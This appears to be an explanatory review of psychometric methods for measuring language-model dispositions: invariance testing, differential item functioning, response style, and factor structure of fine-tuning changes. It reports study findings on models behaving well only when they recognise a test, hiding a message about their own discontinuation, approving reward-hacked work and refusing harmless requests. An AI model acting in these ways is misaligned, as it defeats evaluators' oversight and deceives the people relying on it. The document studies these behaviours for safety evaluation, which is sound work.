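Each constraint worsens the fit a little even if it is true, so the analyst needs a limit on how much worse the fit can get. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) uses the common limits of a 0.010 fall in CFI and a 0.015 rise in RMSEA. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy* (2025) allows a change of 0.01 in either.

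*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tested invariance at all four levels, using answers that a language model generated for simulated men and women. CFI was 0.954 at the configural level, 0.953 at the metric level, 0.932 at the scalar level and 0.931 at the strict level. The metric step lowered CFI by only 0.001, but the scalar step lowered it by 0.021, about twice the usual limit. The researchers call the evidence for scalar invariance limited, so comparing the two groups' average positions on these factors isn't justified. The small drop at the strict level doesn't change this, because the strict model keeps the equal intercepts that worsened the fit at the scalar level.

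If invariance fails for only a few items, the analyst can let those items' parameters differ between groups and hold the rest equal. This is called partial invariance.

### An intercept difference mistaken for a disposition

Suppose two groups of models have the same average position, zero, on a factor of misbehavior. A deception test has a loading of 0.8 in both groups, but its intercept is 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, perhaps because the judge dislikes the way group B's models write. The average scores are

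A: 0 + 0.8 × 0 = 0

B: 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.5

An analyst who assumes equal intercepts must attribute the gap to the factor. The analyst therefore reports that group B's disposition is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 standard deviations worse, although the two groups have the same disposition.

More tests can expose the mistake. The four invented misbehavior scores from earlier have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If only the deception intercept differs, the other three tests show no gap between the groups, and the scalar model fits badly. If the judge adds 0.5 to all four of one group's scores, the gaps imply differences of 0.63, 0.71, 0.83 and 1.00 on the factor. These disagree, so a large enough sample would still reveal the problem.

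But suppose the judge adds 0.50, 0.44, 0.38 and 0.31. Every test now gives the same difference of about 0.63, so no analysis of these four tests could distinguish the judge's bias from a worse disposition in group B. A test of scalar invariance therefore always relies on the assumption that bias does not affect all the scores in proportion to their loadings.

In item response theory, a failure of invariance in a single item is called differential item functioning (DIF). The item can be harder for one group than for another at the same trait level, which corresponds to a difference in intercepts, or it can discriminate less well in one group, which corresponds to a difference in loadings. To detect DIF, an analyst needs anchors, which are DIF-free items used to put the groups on a common scale.

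### Comparing models with people

Most invariance tests involving language models use personality questionnaires to compare the models with people. Safety evaluators need a different comparison, but these studies show what can happen when someone gives a test to a new population.

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire about the Big Five traits. To get variation in the answers, they told each model to answer as 100 different personas, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practices yoga every day. Without a persona or a preset first answer, the models gave the same answer to most items every time, which left too little variation for factor analysis.

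*Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) used an older Big Five questionnaire with 150 generic personas, each described in four or five sentences, and 1,000 personas built mostly from the demographic details of real participants in a BBC survey.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, compared three GPT models with 365 people in the United Kingdom on the HEXACO-60, a questionnaire that measures six traits. They collected about 400 sets of answers from each model, without personas and at randomly chosen temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is).

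The table shows how well the expected structure fitted in each case. Petrov and colleagues report IFI, an index similar to CFI. The figures from Sühr and colleagues are for questionnaires where the model could see its earlier answers.

| Study | Respondents | CFI or IFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues | People (a different questionnaire) | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| | GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
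| | GPT-3.5 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| | Llama 2 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Petrov and colleagues | People | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| | GPT-4, generic personas | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| | GPT-3.5, generic personas | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| | GPT-3.5, demographic personas | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| | GPT-4, demographic personas | No solution | No solution |
| Peereboom and colleagues | People | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| | GPT-3.5 | Impossible values | Impossible values |
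| | GPT-4 | No solution | No solution |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | Too little variation | Too little variation |

The factor structure fitted language models' responses worse than people's almost everywhere. But the human data also missed the usual CFI threshold by a wide margin, so a poor fit alone doesn't show that a model differs from people. Sühr and colleagues and Peereboom and colleagues point out that they could not formally compare the groups, because the structure must first fit within each group. The models' responses did not pass this first test, known as the configural level.

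When Sühr and colleagues split each trait into its three subscales, the fit for people improved from 0.79 to 0.90, while the fit for GPT-4 fell from 0.78 to 0.55. A one-factor model is equivalent to a model with three perfectly correlated factors, so allowing three correlated factors should not make the fit noticeably worse. Either the analysis forced the subscales to be uncorrelated or some of the estimates failed, and in both cases the comparison with people may be unfair.

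A good fit can also mislead when loadings are low. Petrov and colleagues also fitted confirmatory models to questionnaires on aggression, creative self-belief, and positive and negative emotion. On the aggression questionnaire, GPT-3.5 with demographic personas had an excellent RMSEA of 0.03, but its loadings were 0.40 or lower. With loadings around 0.3, items correlate at only about 0.09, so even a model with the wrong structure predicts the correlations with little error. The most encouraging result came from GPT-3.5 with generic personas on the emotion questionnaire, which had high loadings, an IFI of 0.93 and an RMSEA of 0.08, though Petrov and colleagues still call that fit tenuous.

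An analyst who skipped these checks could wrongly conclude from Peereboom and colleagues' results that GPT-3.5 is crueler and more prone to rage than people, because its average scores on sadistic cruelty and entitled rage were higher. But GPT-3.5's scores on those traits correlated at about +0.4 with its scores on honesty and humility, whereas the correlations in people were negative. The dark-trait questionnaire also failed the KMO check for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so there was little reason to think it measured any trait in either model.

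*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025, revised in 2026), by members of the same group as the 2023 study, gives a simpler example. GPT-4 completed the BFI-2 100 times without a persona. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loaded on open-mindedness at 0.60 in a sample of people but at 0.25 in GPT-4's answers. The trait therefore explained 36% of the item's variance in people and 6% in GPT-4's answers.

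They conclude that nobody can use the item to measure GPT-4's personality. That conclusion is sensible, but the comparison doesn't establish a failure of metric invariance because it uses standardized loadings, which fall when respondents vary less on the trait. If the variance in open-mindedness across GPT-4's 100 runs were about 12% of the variance across people, a loading of 0.60 would shrink to 0.25 even if the item worked identically for both. Repeated runs of one model could easily be that similar, and 18 of the 60 items had no variance. A proper test of metric invariance compares unstandardized loadings.

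The same concern applies to *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025). Münker collected 1,000 sets of answers to a 32-item humor styles questionnaire from each of six open models, with 7 to 123 billion parameters, and compared the correlations between items with those from 1,071 people. The study used cosine similarity, which has the same formula as Tucker's congruence coefficient, rather than CFA. The average similarity was 0.82 between random subsamples of 100 people, but only 0.05 between the models and people. No two models had a similarity above 0.09. A separate search for clusters of items found the expected four in the human data but between two and eight in the models' answers.

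Münker interprets this as a fundamentally different way of representing humor, but the answers may just have had little structure. The 1,000 "respondents" had no personas, so they differed mainly through random sampling, and correlations that are mostly noise would not resemble those from any other group.

### Whether newer models changed these results

The results from 2023 and 2024 are about GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which developers have since replaced. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) found that models' answers to a questionnaire on study habits partly reproduced its theoretical five-factor structure. Parallel analysis retained five factors for Claude and Mistral, four for Gemini, six for GPT and seven for Llama.

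*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. A digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person, usually with information about that person in its prompt. The study compared people with twins given several levels of information about them. It used a form of network analysis that groups items into communities and gives each item a loading on its community.

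On the first Big Five questionnaire, Gemma 4 reproduced the expected five communities however much information it had. gpt-oss-120b did so in four conditions, DeepSeek V4-Flash in three, and Qwen 3.5 Plus in one. But no comparison achieved metric invariance. Loadings differed significantly for more than half of the items and were often stronger in the twins. On a second questionnaire, every comparison achieved partial metric invariance, but the human answers did not separate cleanly into the five traits.

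Newer models can therefore pass the configural test that older ones failed, but they still fail the metric one. Better models may not explain all of the change, because a twin's prompt includes a real person's earlier answers, which give the model much more information than a persona detail such as liking yoga. But Gemma succeeded even with little information, which suggests that the models did improve. For now, there is no good justification for comparing average trait scores between models and people.

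### Safety prompts in different languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested for DIF in the kind of items safety evaluators use. They ran 315 harmful prompts in ten languages on 16 models from five developers. They tested most models at several sampling settings, for 61 configurations in total. Ten answers per prompt gave 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 graded for safety.

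Their model extends the two-parameter logistic model:

P = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

P is the probability of a safe response. θ is the safety of the language model in English, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in the language being tested. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and α is the prompt's discrimination. τ, the DIF term, is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language that the other terms don't account for. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

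Without further assumptions, an analyst could raise γ and lower every τ by the same amount, and the predictions would not change. Zhang, Patel and colleagues therefore chose the 40 anchor prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and required their τ values to stay near zero. They also used a prior that shrinks the other τ values toward zero unless the data clearly support larger ones. A related ambiguity remains between γ and δ. If all models become less safe in Swahili, an analyst can attribute the change to either the language or the models, and the split depends only on the priors.

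This ambiguity is one reason *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) avoids item-level DIF tests, which require groups matched on ability. Language itself affects how well models perform, so that matching is difficult. The paper instead checks whether items keep the same order of difficulty and discrimination in every language.

After accounting for each language's general effect on difficulty, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. This extra difficulty, τ, was especially large for prompts about theft, property crime and weapons. When τ was left out, the model's chance of ranking a random safe response above a random unsafe one fell from 0.940 to 0.888.

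Some of them came from translation errors. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and another turned "roofie a drink" into "steal a drink". Advice on warming up a car is harmless, but it probably counts against the model. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the 50 prompts with the most extreme τ values, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in τ overall. Native speakers also examined 30 extreme prompts with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution.

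A plain average would have hidden all this, along with the fact that 22 of the 61 configurations, including every version of Grok, were least safe in English. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Accounting for replies that showed the model hadn't understood the question changed its rates by less than one percentage point.

The study has two limits that matter for someone with a new model. It gives each prompt the same discrimination α in every language, so it assumes the equivalent of metric invariance and tests only for shifts in difficulty. Also, when the researchers left out a family of language models and predicted its responses, the full statistical model scored 0.834, while using how often the other families had answered the same prompt safely in the same language scored 0.863.

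### A base model and its fine-tunes

Fine-tuning can change what a score means in the same ways that translation can. Suppose a deception test loads at 0.8 on a misbehavior factor before training and at 0.4 afterwards. The same score, 0.8 above the intercept, then indicates a position of 1 on the factor before training and 2 after it.

Intercepts are probably even easier to change. Training a model on bad medical advice will raise its harmful-advice score whether or not its other behavior changes. If the score rises by 1.4 and its loading is 0.7, an analyst who assumes equal intercepts will infer that the factor rose by 2. If deception has a loading of 0.8, the analyst will then predict that the deception score will rise by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which may never happen. Domingues and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting only misbehavior outside the training domain.

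The position paper makes a similar argument about capability. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so fine-tuning a model on law would raise its average much more than fine-tuning it on chemistry, but it would be absurd to say that the law model had gained more general intelligence. The paper concludes that researchers cannot assume measurement invariance among models with different fine-tuning. It does not test this claim, and no published study appears to have tested the four levels of invariance on base models and their fine-tunes.

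This is difficult partly because a base model is a single respondent and a factor model needs many. A researcher could fine-tune many base models on the same data and compare the group before and after training. This would show whether the same factor separates the models both times. A design that requires training fewer models would run one base model and one fine-tuned model under several hundred personas each. But its factor would describe how a single model's behavior varies with the persona, which may not be the factor on which different fine-tuned models vary.

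A study comparing models before and after fine-tuning would need to use the same prompts and the same judge for both groups, and the judge should not know which group an answer comes from. The scores would also have to vary within each group. Ordinary models rarely give misaligned answers to the standard questions, so scores on many questions would vary too little before fine-tuning to estimate those questions' loadings. Harder prompts or finer scoring scales might solve this. Each fine-tuned model also resembles the base model it came from, so the analysis should allow their residuals, the parts of their scores that the factors don't explain, to correlate.

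The number of respondents needed depends on which change the researcher wants to detect. With the four invented scores, about 45 respondents per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an intercept shift of 0.5 on the deception test, if the loadings were already known. A drop in the deception loading from 0.8 to 0.6 would lower the correlation between deception and harmful advice from 0.56 to 0.42, and detecting that difference from those two scores alone would take about 460 respondents per group. Using all four scores would reduce that number somewhat. The 104 fine-tunes from Domingues and colleagues come from only eight base models, which are far too few to form the other group.

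An evaluator with only one new fine-tune cannot estimate its loadings or intercepts. The evaluator can at most calculate a person-fit statistic for it.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could also break invariance. Suppose a base model and its fine-tune are equally disposed to deceive users, but the fine-tune recognizes tests more often and behaves well when it does. The fine-tune will score as less deceptive despite having the same position on the factor, and an analyst who assumes equal intercepts will wrongly report that fine-tuning reduced the disposition to deceive.

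If the fine-tune recognizes only the more artificial prompts, its scores will improve on those and stay the same on realistic ones. This is ordinary DIF, and an evaluator could detect it by using the realistic prompts as anchors. The evaluator would have to choose these anchors without using the scores, for example by taking prompts from real conversations, because a procedure that picks the prompts on which the groups differ least could easily pick artificial ones if most of the test is artificial.

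If the fine-tune recognizes every prompt as a test, its scores may improve everywhere, roughly in proportion to the loadings, and this will look like a better disposition. The person-fit check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly missed most runs in which a model was extra cautious on every item. More prompts of the same kind would not help. The evaluator would need evidence of how the model behaves when it detects no sign of a test, such as records of its actual use, scored in the same way.

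## Separating dispositions from response style and situation

Models' scores on different tests can correlate for reasons other than a shared disposition. One is response style, a habit of answering a certain way regardless of an item's content. Another is that all the tests put the models in the same kind of situation. Either can produce a strong factor, and running the same tests on more models won't show that the factor isn't a disposition.

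### How a response style becomes a factor

The best-known response style is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that acquiescence shifts people's survey answers by about 10%.

Suppose a model answers 4 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It would score as anxious on a test of statements like the first and as calm on a test of statements like the second.

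Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two influences with a simple model of each answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is its response bias and ε is noise. The key k is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one, so the trait moves the two kinds of answer in opposite directions while the bias moves them in the same direction. If F is the average answer to ordinary items and R the average answer to reversed ones, the estimates are

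θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m

The model that answered 4 twice has a θ of 3 and a b of 1, so it is average on anxiety and has a strong tendency to agree.

Factor analysis cannot separate a trait from response bias without reversed items. Suppose that, across models, response bias has a variance of 0.85, the trait (anxiety) 0.15 and the noise in each item 1. Any two ordinary items then correlate at (0.85 + 0.15)/2 = 0.50. Ten such items give a single factor with loadings of 0.71 and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, and the result would be identical if the variances of bias and trait were swapped. If five of the items are replaced with reversed ones, scored so that a high number still means anxious, an ordinary item and a reversed one correlate at (0.15 − 0.85)/2 = −0.35, and alpha falls to 0.22.

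Safety tests have the same weakness. On refusal tests, the over-refusal prompts discussed earlier work as reversed items, which is why they exposed a strictness factor. A sycophancy test also needs users who are right, because if the user is always wrong, a model that contradicts everybody will look honest.

### How much of the variation is style

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and 24 measures of risk preference. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people on the questionnaire and 1,507 on the risk measures. About half the questionnaire's items are reversed, so a high answer indicates less of the trait. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high average answers on ordinary items should have low averages on reversed ones. Depending on the trait, the correlation between the two averages was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people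 and between +0.61 and +0.81 in language models.

For a correlation r, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the systematic variance, which is 81% to 90% for the models and 9% to 16% for people. Leaving out the five models that each gave the same number to every item only lowers the models' range to about 78% to 87%.

Some models lean toward disagreeing, so the bias is not simply acquiescence. It was only slightly smaller in larger open models. The ten proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open ones and 0.09 for the average person. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, but the figures of 81% to 90% probably overstate the problem for the strongest current models.

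Misreading reversed items could produce the same pattern. A model that ignored reversals would answer reversed and unreversed items alike, and the formula would count even real differences in the trait as bias. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) examined models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and in five of them the apparent tendency to agree came almost entirely from reversed items, which suggests trouble with reversed wording. Meyer and colleagues checked one version of this explanation by dropping reversed items that contain a negation. The correlations changed by at most 0.08, so difficulty with words like "not" is unlikely to be the cause.

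Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for what different questionnaires have in common. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, emotion, values and well-being, one item at a time. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model, weighting the items by their loadings on the questionnaire's first factor or component, and ran a PCA on these scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%. With random scores in a table of this size, the first component would explain about 8%.

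They call the component the "Pinocchio dimension" and interpret it as partly a readiness to claim inner experience and partly social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Three raters who did not know the hypothesis judged 289 of the items on six properties. Models higher on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life (a standardized coefficient of 0.23) and less with socially desirable items (−0.41). But the six ratings explained only 22.1% of the differences in how items related to the component, and some items did not fit the interpretation well. For example, models high on the component agreed more that their coworkers were friends, and less with some statements about worry and loneliness.

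Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. The models then disagreed with each other much less on some items, and a score built from those items correlated with the component at 0.86. The researchers take this as support for the inner-experience interpretation. However, the score is a weighted average of how strongly a model agrees with the items, so a general habit of agreeing would also raise it.

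The component does not simply reflect which company made the model. Scores ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, and two OpenAI models were far apart, with GPT-5.4 Pro at −10.34 and GPT-5.4 at 1.42.

Models may also answer consistently because they recognize what a question is about. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) rewrote the items of a Big Five questionnaire so that the trait was less obvious. The answers then grouped less strongly by trait. A measure of this grouping fell from 0.49 to 0.24, and it fell in all eight models. The decline was smaller and less certain on a questionnaire about values.

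### Self-reports and behavior

Response style can also distort measures based on what models choose rather than what they say about themselves. Three of the risk measures in the study by Meyer and colleagues are choices between gambles, and they had this problem. A model that always picks option B appears risk-seeking when B is the risky option and risk-averse when A is.

Across all 29 measures, the larger the share of reversed items, the less consistent the models seemed, with a correlation of −0.95 (−0.41 in people). The average correlation between items was 0.61 on measures with few or no reversed items and close to zero on balanced ones. Meyer and colleagues conclude that behavioral tasks do not avoid this problem.

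That is fair for these tasks, but choosing between two labeled gambles is still much like filling in a questionnaire. In one task, the reversed problems also differ in whether the gambles involve gains or losses, so a model that takes more risks with losses could appear to prefer a label.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' self-reports with their open-ended behavior. Earlier comparisons used human questionnaires, so a poor match might just mean that human traits don't suit language models. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to agree or disagree with, about half of them reverse-scored, and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Each of the 25 models answered every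 item 30 times.

An exploratory factor analysis of the statements gave five factors, based on the 100 statements that each loaded clearly on a single factor. To test whether the factors predicted behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to 20 everyday prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these responses, and three language model judges rated all of them. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

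| Factor | What high scorers say they do | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user, structure answers | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stay in scope, withhold judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Give original, confident opinions | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
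| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves had almost no relation to what people saw. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as two standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, though models' self-reported verbosity correlated only weakly with how many words they wrote (0.12). The two kinds of self-report, statements and scenarios, ranked the models in unrelated orders even when they covered the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07.

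The usual checks did little to reveal this problem. Alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the loadings from the first 15 runs matched those from the last 15 with a congruence of at least 0.957. Both halves contain the same 25 models, so the match shows that each model's self-descriptions are consistent across runs, but it doesn't show whether other models would have the same factors. However, parallel analysis suggested 19 factors rather than five, and CFI was only 0.65 even when items could load on several factors.

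Self-reported responsiveness correlates at 0.53 with a language model judge's ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings, so checking self-reports against the judge alone could be mistaken for validation. The difference between the correlations is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it is one of several comparisons, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

Twenty prompts may be too few to bring out these tendencies. Self-reported guardedness correlated at 0.39 with a count of refusal phrases, but the confidence interval includes zero. Contreras set that count aside because people rated models that used more of these phrases as less guarded. Still, the human ratings were reliable enough that accurate self-reports would have produced correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, but the average was 0.09. Zhao and colleagues also found that self-reports had little to do with how agents worked.

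### What remains after removing response style

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, make the best case that something individual remains. Ten open models rated words on 14 scales, such as how positive, concrete or masculine each word is. With 107,083 words and five repetitions, this gave 74.9 million ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff split each rating into parts:

y = μ + τ + β + ι + ε

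μ is the overall average. τ is the consensus about a word, β is a model's habit of rating everything high or low, ι is the model's own deviation on that particular word, and ε is noise that changes from one repetition to the next. Repetitions are essential, because without them nobody could tell ι from ε.

Consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average, and idiosyncrasy (ι) for 16.9%. The remaining 51% was bias and noise. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for gender association. It was also coherent across scales, since a model's deviations on one scale were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own deviations on the other 13 as from another model's.

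Some of this idiosyncrasy may still be response style. Suppose the consensus ratings of three words are 3, 5 and 7, and one model answers 1, 5 and 9. Its average is 5, the same as the consensus average, so β is zero and the deviations of −2, 0 and 2 count as idiosyncrasy. But the model may just tend to use the ends of the scale. A disposition can also be mistaken for response style. If a model really does treat everything as morally significant, its high ratings for morality will count as bias, because the scale has no reversed version.

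These studies disagree partly because they define traits differently. Meyer and colleagues treat a trait as a level that should show up equally in ordinary and reversed items, and they find that little variation of that kind remains. They don't conclude that models have no dispositions, since a questionnaire written for people, with items about things like enjoying parties, may be the wrong instrument. Contreras's results weaken that explanation, because self-reports failed even with items designed for language models. For Kriegmair and Wulff, individuality lies in how a model judges particular things, which a questionnaire average would hide.

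Plisiecki and colleagues find a broad component that depends on what the items say, so it can't be only a habit of choosing high numbers. Whether it is a trait depends partly on the definition. A model that describes itself favorably will deny worrying and claim to stay calm, and the formula of Meyer and colleagues will count this as a trait. A safety evaluator would call it a style of self-presentation, because it may be unrelated to what the model does.

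There are strong reasons not to take models' self-reports at face value, but the evidence that models lack dispositions is weak, because none of the four studies measured misbehavior across a range of situations. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the idiosyncrasies they found in models predict any behavior beyond rating words.

### The effect of the situation

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. Each workplace gave the model a chance for "unsanctioned" behavior, such as hiding a message to the chief executive that recommended discontinuing the AI. The researchers varied 12 features of the situation independently. Six were strategic features, which were relevant to whether misbehavior would serve the model's goals. These included a threat of replacement and a conflict between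 the model's assigned goal and the company's. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler and instructions to act independently. The study included 628,653 runs.

The statistical model for each run is

P = σ(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

P is the probability of unsanctioned behavior, b is the baseline for one model in one environment, and each c is the effect of one feature F on the log odds. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds.

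Strategic features had about as much explanatory power as other features. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it to avoid misaligned actions, and telling it how independently to act. Where goals and goal conflicts had a significant effect, they increased unsanctioned behavior in 92% of cases. Whether the behavior would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't carefully calculating consequences.

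The ranking of models changed greatly between environments. The table gives the rates of unsanctioned behavior for six models in four environments.

| Model | Did not send a requested email | Hid a message about its own discontinuation | Approved a model despite reward hacking | Failed to flag a wrong security decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 3% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4% | 0% | 79% | 99% |
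| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 43% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 25% | 63% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 2% | 100% | 9% |

The 11 environments come from six basic scenarios, some with two or three versions. Across the three versions of the hidden-message scenario, the models' rates correlate at about 0.99, so a factor analysis of those three would find a nearly perfect general factor. With one version of each scenario, the correlations average about 0.11 and range from −0.41 to 0.81. A factor estimated from one kind of test may therefore describe little beyond that kind of test.

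Factors other than disposition also lowered the average. In the last two environments in the table, Järviniemi and colleagues found that some models had misunderstood the task and many had not read all the files. Among the other four environments, the average correlation rises to about 0.51. This better supports a general factor, but the correlation may reflect another difference between developers, since OpenAI's models had low rates in all four and both versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro had high rates.

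Unsanctioned behavior also isn't always bad. Claude 4.5 models almost never failed to send the email unless there was a goal conflict, and when they didn't send it, they often asked the user to clarify first. That could be sensible caution, so a factor that combined it with hiding messages would be hard to interpret.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend measuring both how often a behavior occurs and how that rate changes with the situation. Suppose a new model rarely interferes with its own shutdown. It may be less disposed to preserve itself, or it may just interfere less with any process that people have set up. Varying whether the model is under threat helps distinguish these explanations. A model that misbehaves 5% of the time with or without a threat has the same average rate as one that misbehaves 1% of the time without a threat and 9% with one, but only the second responds to threats.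 Voudouris and colleagues define a disposition as this kind of pattern of change across situations.

Comparing situations also removes some response style. In the formula, the baseline b cancels when you subtract the log-odds without a threat from the log-odds with one, much as it cancels in F − R for the questionnaire. But a difference is noisier than the two measurements it comes from. If two independent rates each have a standard error of 2 percentage points, their difference has a standard error of 2.8 points.

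### Choosing data for a factor analysis

A factor analysis of dispositions should use scored behavior, with self-reports at most as a separate set of variables for comparison. Each disposition needs tests on which opposite habits score well, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, or disagreeing with users who are wrong and agreeing with users who are right. The analyst should keep the two halves as separate columns, because averaging them would hide cases where a model does well on one only by doing badly on the other. Using at least two scoring methods, spread across the behaviors, would help distinguish a disposition from the quirks of a judge.

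The tests should also cover several unrelated scenarios, with features such as threats and oversight varied independently within each. The number needed depends on how strongly scores correlate across scenarios. At an average correlation of 0.11, a model's average over ten scenarios would have a reliability of only 0.55, and reaching 0.80 would take 33 scenarios. At a correlation of 0.51, four would be enough to reach 0.80. Versions of one scenario don't count as separate scenarios. The analyst should run every model on every scenario several times, to separate a model's general level from its reaction to one scenario and from chance.

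Rare behavior is also hard to study. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in their first attempts, so they rewrote the environments until some appeared. They tested the changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of features to avoid tailoring the environments to one model or hypothesis. A factor analyst who drops every prompt on which all models behave well faces the same risk. It is safest to choose the prompts with one set of models and estimate the loadings with another.

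## The structure of changes produced by fine-tuning

The most useful factor analysis for someone evaluating a new fine-tune would cover other fine-tunes of the same model. Its table would have one row for each fine-tune and one column for each behavior, and every entry would be a change:

d = x − x₀

Here x is the fine-tuned model's score and x₀ is the score of the base model, meaning the model before this fine-tuning (usually one already trained to chat).

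With a single base model, the subtraction doesn't change the factors, because subtracting the same x₀ from every entry in a column leaves the correlations unchanged. The subtraction matters when the table includes several base models, since a fine-tune may score badly on deception only because its base already did.

A rise of the same size in every fine-tune doesn't produce a factor either, because it adds no variance to any measure. Emergent misalignment can therefore raise the average on many measures without producing a general factor.

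### Why the factors may differ from those of released models

The scores of released models can correlate because the models differ in developer and capability. Fine-tunes of one model start without those differences. They differ in training data, amount of training and method, so their scores may correlate for other reasons, or not at all.

The amount of training alone can produce a perfect general factor. Suppose a researcher saves copies of a model at several points during training on bad medical advice, and every kind of misbehavior grows in proportion to the amount of training. A copy with half the final rise in deception also has half the final rise in dangerous content, so the two changes have a correlation of 1 across copies. That correlation would not help predict the effects of fine-tuning on other data, which might raise deception without changing dangerous content. Damage to the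 model can also make many scores change together, because a model that has become worse at following instructions may do worse on many tests at once.

Pooling several base models adds another source of correlation, as in this invented table:

| Base model | Training data | Change in deception | Change in dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Insecure code | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A | Bad legal advice | 0.5 | 0.7 |
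| B | Insecure code | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | Bad legal advice | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Across all four rows, the two changes correlate at 0.6. Subtracting each dataset's average leaves only the difference between the base models, and the correlation becomes 1 because training affects model A more than model B in both columns. Subtracting each base model's average instead leaves only the difference between the datasets, and the correlation becomes −1.

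An evaluator who knows the base model needs the correlation of −1 among that model's fine-tunes. Among fine-tunes of model A, more deception goes with less dangerous content, but the pooled correlation of 0.6 would lead the evaluator to expect the opposite.

### Eight base models and thirteen datasets

Domingues and colleagues designed their benchmark, EMERGE, to measure changes from the base model. It has 3,202 test items on eight behaviors: hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, dangerous content, abusive content, anti-human sentiment, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN). If r is the base model's rate of a behavior and r′ the fine-tune's, the change is

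Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Dividing by 1 − r gives the increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible. An increase from 0.6 to 0.8 becomes 0.5, while an increase from 0 to 0.2 stays at 0.2. This adjustment matters most for deception, which the base models already showed in 40% to 70% of the test responses.

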